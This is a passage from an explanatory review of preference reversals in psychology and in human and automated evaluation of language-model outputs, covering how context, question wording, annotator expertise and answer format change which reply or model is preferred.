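Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. The students knew what a good grade was, but not whether ten KY programs was a lot. On a four-point scale of how clear an idea they had of each quality, grades scored 3.7 and programming experience 2.1. A quality that people cannot evaluate on its own has little influence when they judge a single option, but more when they can compare two.

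A further experiment, with 202 students, tested this explanation directly by making one quality easier to judge. It compared two CD players, one with less sound distortion and the other with room for more discs. Students who saw both would pay more for the one with less distortion ($228 against $204), while students who saw only one would pay more for the one that held more discs ($256 against $212). When Hsee told other students the range of distortion found in most players on the market, the reversal disappeared. Even among students who saw only one player, offers were higher for the one with less distortion ($222 against $177). This is stronger evidence than the hiring study because Hsee changed how easy distortion was to judge and kept the products the same.

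Similarly, an annotator without the article probably has difficulty judging a summary's coverage, because they can notice a missing fact only if a second summary mentions it.

Separate judgements can break the rule that a reversal requires a trade-off. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued 24 intact pieces more highly than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. The rule holds for pairwise comparisons in which annotators notice all the relevant differences, but a score given to a single output may depend on how it compares with whatever else the annotator has in mind.

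### Choosing the better or rejecting the worse

In *Choosing versus Rejecting*, Shafir (1993) reported that people do not always give opposite answers when asked which option is better and which is worse. In one problem, participants decided which of two divorced parents should have custody of a child. One parent was average in most respects. The other had a very close relationship with the child and an above-average income, but travelled a lot for work and had minor health problems. When asked whom to award custody, 64% of participants named the second parent, and 55% named the same parent when asked whom to deny custody. These figures would add up to 100% if the two questions produced opposite answers, but they added up to 119%.

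Shafir proposes that people look for strengths when they choose and for weaknesses when they reject. An option with many of both therefore gets more than its share of both choices and rejections. In the formula, choosing raises the weights on good features and rejecting raises the weights on bad ones.

Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed outcomes. Many Labs 2, a large project that reran well-known psychology experiments, found a small effect in the opposite direction for the custody problem, according to FORRT's replication entry *Choosing versus rejecting*. Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, gave all eight of Shafir's problems to 1,026 people. Two problems produced an effect similar to Shafir's, two produced the opposite effect and four produced none. The total for the custody problem was 101.8%.

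Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, reply that the meaning of the descriptions had changed. When they asked people to rate each feature, the supposedly neutral parent now looked quite attractive, partly because average working hours had come to seem a good thing. They wrote two new versions of the custody problem with features chosen according to current ratings, and the totals were 128% among 552 people and 119% among 564. The effect can therefore still occur, but because the researchers selected features to suit their hypothesis, the results give little indication of how often it would occur with options not designed to produce it.

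A rival account, accentuation, holds that people feel a greater need to justify a choice than a rejection, so every difference between the options counts for more when they choose. In the formula, this multiplies all the weights by the same number, which raises the leading option's win rate but cannot change which option leads. The replication by Chandrashekar and colleagues largely fits this pattern. In one problem, 85% of people chose one lottery, but only 67% kept it when asked which to give up. In another, 9% voted for one candidate, and 29% kept that candidate when asked whom to reject. In six of the seven problems with two options, the leading option led by more when people chose than when they rejected, though some of the differences were small. *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility* (2024) argues for this account from the same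 pair of studies.

However, accentuation cannot explain the first of the new custody problems, in which the majority preference reversed. Of those asked to award custody, 71% chose the parent with strong good and bad points, and 57% of those asked to deny custody chose the same parent. Both mechanisms probably operate, and the choice of options affects which one dominates. For summaries, the pairs most at risk of a reversal would be those in which one output is bland and the other has both striking strengths and obvious faults.

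### Stable preferences and constructed ones

These experiments bear on a long dispute about what a preference is. On the traditional view, people already have preferences, and a question measures them with some error. Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) sets out the alternative, that people often work out a preference only when someone asks, using whatever the question brings to mind. Tversky thought that perhaps the main evidence for this second view was that people's choices depend on how they are asked.

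The two views lead to different predictions. If annotators have a stable preference and misreport it at random a fraction e of the time, a true win rate p becomes an observed win rate of 0.5 + (p − 0.5)(1 − 2e). A true rate of 80% with errors one time in five would appear as 68%. Such errors move a win rate towards 50% but never past it, unless annotators misreport their preference more than half the time. Annotators should therefore prefer the same model under two equivalent questions, given enough data, and the results should be closer when annotators take more care. If annotators instead construct their preferences, they can prefer different models under equivalent questions, in a direction that an evaluator could predict from the task, and taking more care may not help.

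The results with bets and CD players are strong evidence that preferences are constructed. The mismatches mostly went in one direction and persisted with money at stake and with repetition, and one sentence about the range of distortion removed a reversal. But Lichtenstein and Slovic also found evidence that people care about consistency. They interviewed 11 of the 14 students who had played for money and pointed out the conflict in their answers. Six soon changed an answer. Three more did so after the experimenter explained how someone could exploit them by selling them the riskier bet at their own high price, letting them swap it for the safer bet they preferred, buying that back at their own lower price, and starting again. The other two refused to change anything. One student called the two ways of judging "two different models" and saw no need to reconcile them.

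Neither view has to hold for every judgement. An editor who has commissioned news summaries for years probably has a settled idea of what makes a good one. An annotator who compares summaries of unfamiliar stories for an unknown reader has to decide on the spot how much detail is worth an extra sentence, so the wording of the question can influence the answer more. If annotators prefer one model when asked about general quality and another when asked about main details, the reversal does not help to decide between the two views, because those questions differ in meaning.

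### Judgements that need a purpose

An annotator may also be unable to settle on an answer because the question leaves out something the answer depends on. Karen Spärck Jones, a British computer scientist, argued in *Automatic Summarising: Factors and Directions* (1999) that nobody can properly design or evaluate a summary without considering its purpose. She divided purpose into the situation in which people use the summary, its audience and the use itself. For example, a summary can leave out how the story ends if it helps someone decide whether to read an article, but not if it replaces the article. Shaib and colleagues asked for a general preference, which left annotators to decide all of these factors for themselves.

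The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen calls a value judgement basic if it is "supposed to apply under all conceivable circumstances", and non-basic otherwise. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024), Pitis, Xiao and colleagues argue that many, perhaps most, comparisons of model outputs require non-basic judgements. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor, and the better answer to an etiquette question may depend on where that person lives.

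They express this by making the Bradley-Terry formula depend on the user's intent i, meaning what the user wants from the reply:

P(A beats B | i) = σ(u(i, A) − u(i, B)),

where u(i, A) is how useful output A is to someone with that intent. An annotator who sees only the prompt has to guess the intent, and may have several possibilities in mind. In the version that Pitis and colleagues consider ideal, the annotator averages the usefulness of each output over those possibilities, according to how likely each one is. Suppose A is better than B by 1 for a doctor and worse by 1 for a patient. An annotator who thinks there is a 70% chance that the user is a doctor will put A ahead by 0.4, and one who thinks the chance is 30% will put it behind by 0.4. They disagree only about who is asking. Pitis and colleagues cite agreement of about 65% between annotators on pairwise comparisons, and some of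 the remaining disagreement may come from differing guesses of this kind.

To study such cases, the researchers used GPT-4 Turbo to generate more than 20,000 paired examples in which two contexts favour opposite replies to the same prompt. For a prompt requesting an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one criterion favours verified facts about nutrition and history, and the other favours a discussion of the effect on the food industry. Because they set out to create reversals, the examples show how easily a plausible purpose can reverse a preference, but not how often real users' purposes conflict.

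Some complaints about an output are close to basic. Almost any reader would mark down a news summary for inventing a death toll, whatever they wanted the summary for. A complaint that the summary is too long is non-basic, because the annotator might withdraw it after learning that the reader can't access the article.

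## Experiments that tell annotators who is asking and why

If annotators disagree partly because they picture different people asking the question, telling them who is asking should make them agree more, and could also change which model they prefer. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested both possibilities in *Contextualized Evaluations*. They gave some annotators a description of the person asking and compared their choices with those of annotators who saw only the query.

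### Queries that leave out the person asking

A chatbot asked "Is coffee good for you?" may list benefits such as antioxidants and alertness. That reply could mislead someone with high blood pressure, and the chatbot can't tell from the query whether the person has it. Malaviya and colleagues call a query underspecified when it leaves out context such as who is asking, why, or what would make a reply useful.

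To see how common such queries are, they sampled 3,580 queries from five collections that researchers use to test language models, including 2,500 from Chatbot Arena, and had GPT-4o sort them into overlapping types. It labelled 76% as open-ended (many different detailed answers would be acceptable), 19% as subjective and 18% as incomplete. "What is the best team in the league?" is both subjective and incomplete, since it doesn't name the league. About 27% called for a specific, concise answer.

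The 76% probably overstates how often an annotator needs to know more about the user. One of two answers to an open-ended query can still be better for nearly everyone, for instance if the other contains errors. In a stricter test, Malaviya and colleagues also prompted GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge whether each query needed further context. The output was yes from all three for 1,881 queries, or 53%.

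### Inventing a user for each query

For each of those 1,881 queries, the models wrote up to ten follow-up questions, each with a set of possible answers. For a query about a five-day trip to Switzerland, the questions covered the traveller's budget, favourite activities and companions. Malaviya and colleagues kept only the questions that all three models rated important, about nine per query on average. GPT-4o then chose one answer to each question so that the answers made sense together. An annotator might read that the traveller has a mid-range budget, likes historical sites and is going with family.

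A separate group of 251 people checked the follow-up questions and answers for 154 queries. They considered about 76% of the questions important, so roughly two of the nine details about a typical user would seem unimportant. They found about 90% of the answer sets realistic, 80% diverse and 75% complete. These checks show that the invented users are plausible, but not that they resemble the people who send such queries.

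### Changing the judgement or changing the outputs

Malaviya and colleagues compared three set-ups:

- **No context.** The models receive only the query, and annotators see only the query and the two replies.
- **Context for annotators only.** The models still receive only the query, but annotators also read the follow-up questions and answers.
- **Context for annotators and models.** The models receive the same questions and answers before they write, so their replies can differ from the earlier ones.

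When only the annotators see the context, the outputs are unchanged, so any change in the win rate comes from how the annotators judge them. When the models see it too, the outputs change, and the win rate also depends on how well each model adapts to the user. An evaluator who compares "no context" directly with "context for annotators and models" can't tell the two effects apart.

The researchers chose three pairs of models that ranked next to each other on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard in 2024, so a small shift could be enough to reverse a ranking. For each pair in each set-up, three annotators from the recruitment site Prolific judged each of 100 queries, making 2,700 judgements in all. The majority decided the winner, and the researchers dropped queries on which the annotators split three ways (one for each model and one for a tie). That left between 80 and 93 queries for each figure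 in the table, which gives the percentage won by each model and the percentage tied.

| | No context | Context for annotators only | Context for annotators and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash / tie | 40 / 49 / 11 | 41 / 51 / 9 | 53 / 33 / 14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet / Llama 3.1 405B / tie | 59 / 38 / 4 | 46 / 36 / 18 | 56 / 24 / 20 |
| Gemma 2 27B / Jamba 1.5 Large / tie | 39 / 54 / 7 | 37 / 50 / 13 | 49 / 34 / 16 |

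Malaviya and colleagues conclude that context can flip the ranking of two models. With human annotators, this happened only when the models also received the context. When the replies stayed the same, Gemini, Claude and Jamba led whether or not the annotators saw the context. GPT-4o and Gemma overtook their rivals after all the models wrote new replies for the described user. The human results therefore show that some models adapt to a user better than others, but they include no ranking reversal caused by the annotators' knowledge alone.

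Even the two reversals are uncertain. Excluding ties, GPT-4o's win rate rose from 45% to 62% when the models received the context, and Gemma's rose from 42% to 59%. Each rise is about twice its standard error of eight points, so the new outputs probably did help both models. But Gemma and Jamba were within sampling error of each other in every set-up, and GPT-4o's final lead of 48 queries to 30 is of borderline statistical significance.

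The automated judges, by contrast, changed their preferred model in all three pairs when given context, even though the outputs stayed the same. Claude and Llama had started almost level. Adding context also changed the judges' instruction, from choosing the better response to choosing the one that incorporated more of the user's constraints. The judges may have been responding to this new criterion as much as to the facts about the user.

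### Reversals that an average can hide

Context may still affect people's judgements, even though the human rankings were stable. The standard error was about eight points, so the experiment could easily have missed a ten-point shift in any one pair. Shaib and colleagues' news-monitoring question also described a reader's purpose without changing the summaries, and it left the same uncertainty.

A more basic limitation is that the win rates average over many kinds of people, because each query came with a different invented user. If one model suits beginners and the other suits experts, opposite reversals on individual queries can cancel out and leave the ranking unchanged. To detect this, an evaluator would have to describe the same kind of user for every query, or report results separately for beginners and experts. Malaviya and colleagues do neither for their human win rates.

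Counting reversals on individual queries would also require knowing how often people change their minds anyway. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply only 68% of the time.

A further test by Malaviya and colleagues does compare different kinds of user, but mostly with an automated judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored GPT-4o's ordinary replies from 1 to 5 for their relevance to different people. The scores were higher for users in Western cultures, for those with middle or high incomes, and for young and middle-aged adults. On a sample of 75 queries, human ratings correlated with the automated scores at 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for income, so the finding about income has little human support. The same reply can evidently seem more relevant to one user than to another,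 but this would reverse the ranking of two models only if the other model's replies had a different pattern of strengths.

### Agreement, ties and reasons

Context probably helped annotators agree. Malaviya and colleagues measured agreement on each query as the share of the three judgements that match the most common answer, so three matching judgements score 100% and a two-to-one split scores 67%. Without context, agreement was low, at 66% to 71%. Three people answering at random would average 65% to 69% if they chose a tie 10 to 20% of the time.

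When only the annotators received context, human agreement rose by three to five points for each pair of models, but none of these increases was statistically significant. When the models had the context too, human agreement rose significantly only for Claude against Llama, by about nine points. For automated judges, every increase was significant.

The three small increases are more convincing when combined. The published percentages imply that, across the three pairs, the three annotators each gave a different answer on 53 of 300 queries without context and on 32 with it. Chance would rarely produce a drop that large. Agreement was also higher, at 77 to 83%, for pairs of replies that satisfied different numbers of the user's constraints. The paper compares those figures with a baseline identical to the automated judges' results, which looks like a copying error, but the figures are also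 well above the human baseline.

Ties became more common in most comparisons. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that people have no clear preference when both replies take the context into account. This could explain the ties when both models had received the context, but not why ties between Claude and Llama rose from 4% to 18% when neither model had received it. In that case, annotators may have found that both replies neglected the user's needs to a similar degree.

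Annotators also explained each choice in a sentence or two, and GPT-4o sorted the explanations into those about surface qualities, such as style, tone and length, and those about content. For people and automated judges combined, explanations about surface qualities were five to seven percentage points less common with context. Part of this drop may come from how the categories are defined. "Follows the context" counts as a reason about content, and only annotators who had received context could give it. An annotator who knows that the user wants a short answer may also describe a preference for brevity as meeting the user's needs.

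### The checklist before the preference

Annotators with context read about the user and then, before choosing between two replies, had to mark whether each reply satisfied each of the user's constraints. With nine constraints, that meant 18 judgements. Annotators without context were not asked to do this before giving their overall preference.

The checklist could account for much of the difference between the groups. It makes people read both replies closely and gives them two tallies to compare. Two annotators who rely on the tallies will tend to agree, will call a tie when the tallies match, and will mention constraints instead of style in their explanations. The results showed all of these effects. A fourth group that read about the user without completing the checklist would have separated the effect of the description from that of the checklist. The experiment supports giving annotators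 context together with a checklist, but it doesn't show whether a description of the user would be enough by itself.

### Beginners and advanced programmers

Itzhak and colleagues' coding comparisons avoid the averaging problem because each win rate is for a single described user. The reversal between beginners and advanced developers also appeared when GPT-5.1 was compared with the older GPT-4o. For the same set of answers, the automated judges gave GPT-5.1 a win rate of 9% for the beginner and 88% for the advanced developer.

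Itzhak and colleagues also had six graduate students judge a small sample that included this pair of models. On the 24 items that used the original prompts, the students agreed with the automated judges about 89% of the time, which suggests that people would reverse their preference too. But the researchers had excluded items on which the automated judges disagreed too much, and they don't report separate human win rates for the two users.

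The descriptions also specified that the beginner wanted detailed explanations and the advanced developer wanted concise, technical ones, so each came close to naming a criterion. Results with another profile suggest that these wishes mattered more than skill. The researchers based that profile on a YouTube channel for experienced programmers whose presenter values simple, tutorial-style explanations. For this expert, GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B only 28% of the time, compared with 91% for the original advanced developer, though the test covered only 25 problems.

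As in Malaviya and colleagues' experiment, giving the models information about the user changed the results again. When the researchers rewrote the prompts to include the beginner's needs, GPT-5.1's win rate against GPT-4o rose from 9% to 94%. An evaluator who tested only the original prompts would have advised beginners against GPT-5.1, even though it served them well when they explained what they wanted.

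### Annotators with different expertise

The clearest case of people's preferences reversing while the outputs stay the same comes from changing who the annotators are. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared passages by trained writers with passages by ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, all imitating well-known authors. The judges were 28 people from graduate creative-writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers.

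The researchers report odds ratios, which compare the AI passage's odds of winning with the human passage's odds. If the AI passage wins a share p of the comparisons, the ratio is (p/(1 − p))². For writing quality, the ratio was 0.13 among the trained writers and 1.82 among the general readers, which correspond to AI win rates of about 27% and 57%. The confidence intervals lie on opposite sides of 50%, so the trained writers' preference for the human passages and the general readers' preference for the AI passages are both unlikely to be due to chance.

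This study compares AI with human writers, so it doesn't establish that the ranking of two models would reverse. The trained writers had also written the human passages, although none judged their own, and they may have favoured the kind of prose they were trained to write. The reversal disappeared when the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's books. Both groups then preferred the AI passages, with win rates of 58% and 70%.

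Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) offer a possible explanation in *The Reader is the Metric*. They fitted a separate statistical model to the preferences of each of 101 readers, using 17 measurable features of the stories. Readability and richness of vocabulary best predicted the choices of a group of mostly non-expert readers, while the development of themes and emotion mattered more for a mostly expert group. This fits the idea that groups weigh the same qualities differently. But the experts and non-experts came from different studies and read different stories, so some of the contrast may come from the stories themselves.

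### Users with good and bad intentions

Knowing the user's purpose doesn't always change people's preferences, even when it seems highly relevant. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to imagine sending a chatbot a query for either a harmless or a malicious reason. For example, a participant might request classic jokes to put in a coffee-table book or to turn against a group of people. The researchers had prepared the replies, which ranged from a flat refusal to full compliance.

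Participants rated full compliance highest whether or not they imagined a malicious reason for asking. Among the refusals, they preferred a vague, partial answer in both cases. Malicious intent made some reactions to refusals more negative.

People who judge safety as observers react differently. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found in *CASE-Bench* that context had a large and statistically significant effect on such judgements. They paired each of 450 harmful-looking queries with a safe and an unsafe context, and about 21 annotators judged each item, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page. The difference from Zheng and colleagues' result makes sense, because someone who imagines being the malicious user wants the chatbot to comply, while an observer may want it to refuse. An instruction that describes the user therefore also has to tell annotators whether to answer as that user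 or as an observer.

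## Experiments that change the wording or the quality asked about

A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request may give the safest reply and also the least useful one. Researchers who collect judgements for training chatbots therefore often ask about helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Their data give some idea of how often a reply that wins on one question loses on another.

### Helpful replies and harmless replies

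In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues had annotators talk to a model and choose between two replies at each step. In some conversations, the annotators asked for help and chose the more helpful reply. In others, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful one. Because these were separate conversations, the HH-RLHF dataset can't show whether changing the question would reverse the preference between the same two replies.

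People can easily misread a label if they don't know the question behind it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check 49,388 pairs from HH-RLHF, and the model classed 87.2% of the rejected replies as safe. "Rejected" could mean only that the reply was less helpful, and in one example the rejected reply was a refusal.

In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had more than 70 annotators rank the same replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The replies were answers by Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, to questions designed to provoke unsafe replies. Accurate, step-by-step instructions for making methamphetamine would rank high for helpfulness and low for harmlessness. Part of the harmlessness ranking followed from a rule that any reply annotators had already labelled harmless had to rank above any they had labelled harmful.

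### How often criteria conflict

*Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025) counted conflicting labels in BeaverTails and in HelpSteer, which has several criteria. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) and *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) used reward models instead of human annotators. The collections they covered included PKU-SafeRLHF, in which Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) again asked about helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The table also includes the figure from PRIMEAPE, whose annotators compared ordinary chatbot replies and summaries.

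| Collection | Source of the judgements | Pairs in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Annotators | more than 50% |
| BeaverTails and HH-RLHF, new replies | Reward models | about 74% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Reward models, on pairs selected for training | 50–60% |
| HelpSteer | Annotators | more than 10% |
| HelpSteer | Reward models, on pairs selected for training | 58–80% |
| PRIMEAPE | Annotators | 10.2% |

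Ignoring ties, two unrelated criteria would conflict on half of all pairs, so a figure above 50% for helpfulness and harmlessness means that they tend to favour opposite replies. Careless answers alone would not push the share past 50%. The rows of the table are not strictly comparable, because adding criteria makes a conflict more likely. Three unrelated criteria would conflict on 75% of pairs.

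The high figures also depend on how the researchers chose the pairs. BeaverTails consists of replies to provocative questions, where a useful answer is often dangerous. The selection method in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* favours pairs on which the model in training can't satisfy every criterion, so it picks out conflicts between criteria. The 10% from PRIMEAPE is probably a better guide to everyday prompts, although ties lower it.

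*Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab* (Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes how fifteen native English speakers compared 1,242 pairs from that collection on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. They could choose either reply, call both good or call both bad, and had to judge each criterion independently. The overview doesn't report what share of pairs had conflicting judgments, but few of the conflicts can have involved safety, because nearly all of PRIMEAPE's answers on safety were ties.

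These conflicts are all examples of purpose-dependence, since a reply can be more helpful and less safe than another without anyone being inconsistent. They are also conflicts over single pairs of replies. BeaverTails could not have reversed a ranking of models, because one model wrote all the replies.

### A reversal between two summarisers

In *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank summaries separately for overall quality, missing information and irrelevant information. The researchers wrote 100 requests about BBC articles, such as a request for a bullet-point history of a gold mine. For each request, annotators ranked five summaries, four written by OpenAI models and one drafted by a model and edited by a researcher. The scores below run from 1 to 5, and a summary loses a point for each rival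 ranked above it. Higher is better in every column.

| | Overall quality | Missing information | Irrelevant information |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 2.34 | 2.60 | 3.44 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 2.90 | 3.47 | 2.96 |
| text-davinci-003 | 3.24 | 3.70 | 3.71 |
| GPT-4 | 3.97 | 4.07 | 4.21 |
| Edited by a researcher | 3.87 | 3.95 | 4.36 |

The older text-davinci-002 came last on overall quality and on missing information, but beat gpt-3.5-turbo by half a point on irrelevant information. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because even if the gap between the two models typically varied by two points between articles, its standard error over 100 articles would be only 0.2. The order of the two models therefore reverses depending on the quality asked about, which is an example of purpose-dependence. However, the scores are average positions in a ranking of five, so a direct win rate between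 the two could differ somewhat.

GPT-4 and the edited summaries also swapped places, but by margins of 0.10 to 0.15, which chance could easily produce.

Annotators' views on overall quality agreed more closely with their views on missing information (0.61) than with their views on irrelevant information (0.41). Shaib and colleagues' win rates instead suggested somewhat greater concern about clutter. The difference may come from the task, since readers who asked for a timeline will notice a missing event more easily than readers of a general news summary, who don't know what it should include. Evaluators therefore can't assume that the weights behind a general preference for one kind of summary hold for other kinds.

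### What a general question measures

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) compared news summaries by Instruct Davinci, an early OpenAI model, with summaries by freelance writers. Both kinds averaged just over 50 words. Six annotators saw the same 100 pairs and said which summary in each pair contained more facts and which they preferred overall.

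Annotators chose the model's summaries about as often as the writers', both when asked which contained more facts and when asked which they preferred overall. They agreed with each other much more about the number of facts, where Krippendorff's alpha was 0.32, than about overall preference, where it was 0.07, little better than chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual annotators had stable but differing tastes.

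A near-tie under a general question can therefore hide groups of annotators with opposite tastes, and the result depends on who takes part. Only adding annotators, rather than articles, or asking a question that leaves less to taste would remove this dependence.

The evidence that individual annotators have stable tastes is weaker than the evidence that they disagree. One annotator preferred the model in 57% of 100 pairs, but the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 67%, so that person may have had no overall preference. The difference in agreement between questions may also be exaggerated. Zhang and colleagues had rejected applicants whose answers about informativeness differed too much from their own, which would raise agreement on that question in particular.

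Other data on chatbots show the same pattern with a smaller gap. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) reports that annotators agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety when asked about each separately, but only 62% of the time when asked for one preference that combined the two.

A specific question doesn't always produce more agreement than a general one. In Liu and colleagues' study of requested summaries, alpha was 0.44 for overall quality, 0.37 for missing information and 0.26 for irrelevant information. Their general question asked how good the summary was for a written request, which told annotators what the reader wanted, while Zhang and colleagues' general question didn't provide this information. Some criteria are also hard to separate from a general impression. In a pilot, Zhang and colleagues' annotators could not distinguish coherence and relevance from overall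 preference, so the researchers dropped both questions.

An overall preference may also fail to reflect a quality that the evaluator assumes it includes. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) had clinicians choose between pairs of medical answers and rate each answer on several safety criteria. Depending on the criterion, the preferred answer was no safer than the other in 39 to 46% of choices. In about 20% of choices, it was no safer on any criterion. These figures include equal ratings, so the preferred answer was not always less safe in these cases, but they show that a clinician's preference is weak evidence that an answer is safer.

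### Rewording the question

Few studies have changed the wording while trying to keep the quality asked about the same. Li, Weston and Roller (2019) did this in *ACUTE-EVAL* to find questions that annotators would agree on. Annotators saw two whole conversations side by side and picked the better speaker. The study tried 13 wordings of questions about how engaging, interesting, human or knowledgeable a speaker seemed. About 20 people answered each wording.

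For interestingness, 87% of annotators gave the more popular answer when the question told them to suppose one speaker was interesting and the other boring. The share was 82% for "Which speaker is more interesting to talk to?" and 70% for "Which speaker is more boring to talk to?" The last two questions make the same comparison from opposite directions, so a real difference between them would be a framing effect. But with about 20 answers to each, the 12-point gap is smaller than its standard error of about 13 points.

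Li and colleagues' test was unlikely to reveal a reversal, because it used only one pair of conversations for each of the two conversation tasks, chosen by hand so that a person would look clearly better than a weak chatbot. They measured how strongly annotators agreed, and did not compare how models ranked under different wordings of a question about the same quality.

The researchers ranked models under one chosen question for each quality, and the order changed slightly between qualities. The chatbot Lost in Conversation won 52% of comparisons against a rival called Interesting when annotators chose a partner for a long conversation. It won 46% when they chose the more human speaker and 43% when they chose the more interesting one. These figures would mean that the preferred chatbot depends on the quality asked about, but if each comes from about 100 judgements, all three are compatible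 with a true rate of 50%.

The shift was larger when annotators compared a chatbot that could look up facts in Wikipedia with a human speaker. The chatbot won 38% of comparisons on engagingness and 53% on knowledge. The question clearly affected the result, although 53% doesn't establish that the chatbot was ahead on knowledge.

*Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) reused Li and colleagues' wordings because they had produced high agreement among annotators. Li and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't guarantee that annotators understand the question as intended. Their preferred question about engagingness, "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", also specifies a long conversation, and someone who wants a chatbot for quick exchanges might prefer the other speaker.

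### Leading questions

A leading question could favour one model even when the criterion stays the same. In *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?*, Schoch, Yang and Ji (2020) object to asking how much more fluent sentence A is than sentence B, and propose asking how the two compare in fluency. They also describe an evaluator who tells annotators that sentences ending in a full stop are more formal, when the evaluator's own model is the only one that always ends sentences that way. In another case, the example sentences in the instructions happen to resemble one model's outputs.

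All three would be framing effects or closely related biases, but Schoch and colleagues only argue that they could occur. Their examples from text evaluation are hypothetical, and they did not test whether these effects change preferences or rankings. They did measure how often researchers report their questions, and only 8 of 51 studies with human evaluation gave the actual wording.

The likely damage from a question that favours sentence A depends on whether the evaluator shuffles which model supplies that sentence. With shuffling, the question helps each model about equally often, which pulls the win rate towards 50% but should not change which model wins. If sentence A always comes from the evaluator's own model, the same question could change the winner of a close comparison. Shuffling does not correct for instructions that favour one model's style, because the model's sentences have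 that style in either position.

### Three questions about a driving game

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, ran a randomised experiment on question wording in which people judged behaviour in a simple driving game instead of text. Participants learned how the game awarded points and then compared pairs of short paths. In the paper's example, a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and earns 50 for reaching its destination. One path may collect more points straight away while another makes better progress towards the destination.

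The researchers assigned nine people to each of three questions:

- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The question about immediate outcomes moved answers slightly towards the path with more points so far, and the change was statistically significant. The question about decision-making also moved answers in the intended direction, but not significantly. The tests treated each judgement as a data point, but only nine people answered each question and each gave many judgements, so the evidence is weaker than the significance level suggests.

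A second experiment added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. Ten people answered each of three questions, and neither of the two reworded questions had a significant effect of the kind the researchers intended. "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider where the vehicle ended up as well as the points it had collected, but it significantly increased the influence of good decision-making instead. Teaching people to calculate the intended quantity worked more reliably in the original game, where it significantly shifted answers towards both targets.

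Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also used the answers to learn reward functions, which score behaviour much as a reward model scores text. In the first experiment, answers to either reworded question led to near-optimal driving more often than answers to the neutral one when the learning method assumed the matching criterion. With tunnels, the question about where to start helped, but the one about decision-making had mixed results.

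The researchers wanted to change how people expressed their preferences without changing what they valued. But immediate outcomes and good decisions are different criteria, so the result is closer to purpose-dependence than to a framing effect. The experiment asked people to judge individual paths and did not rank models.

### Different priorities for training and evaluation

The questions annotators answer also affect how chatbots trained on their judgements behave, though the effect is hard to isolate. Ji and colleagues collected both separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness and single judgements that balanced the two. They trained versions of three chatbots on each kind. With separate judgements, the trained version of the newest chatbot beat its untrained counterpart 93% of the time on harmlessness and 88% on helpfulness. With single judgements, the figures were 87% and 83%.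 However, the researchers also used a different training method for each kind of judgement, so the question may account for only part of the difference.

A developer can also ask annotators for a single judgement and tell them which quality to prioritise when two conflict. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. They told annotators to prioritise helpfulness to the user while collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, because the researchers cared most about those two qualities.

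Ouyang and colleagues deliberately gave annotators different instructions for training and evaluation. They didn't test the effect of this change, so their results don't show how many preferences it reversed or whether it changed the order of any models. A preference is most likely to reverse when one reply carries out a harmful request and the other declines. An annotator would tend to choose the reply that complies under the training instructions and the one that declines under the evaluation instructions.

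## Experiments that change the answer format or what annotators see

Annotators can judge the same replies differently when the answer format or the material on the screen changes, even if the question barely changes. Evaluators who collect a score for each reply, instead of a choice between two, can treat the reply with the higher score as preferred. Ideally, both formats would favour the same reply.

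### Scores and choices for the same replies

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared the two formats on 500 pairs of replies by Alpaca-7B. Thirteen annotators scored single replies from 1 to 7. Another thirteen saw both replies and chose one or called them equal. Both groups had the same guidelines, which mentioned accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. The researchers combined three annotators' judgements in each format and converted the scores into preferences. The table gives the share of pairs with each combination of results.

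| | Choice: equal | Choice: reply 1 | Choice: reply 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Scores: reply 1 higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
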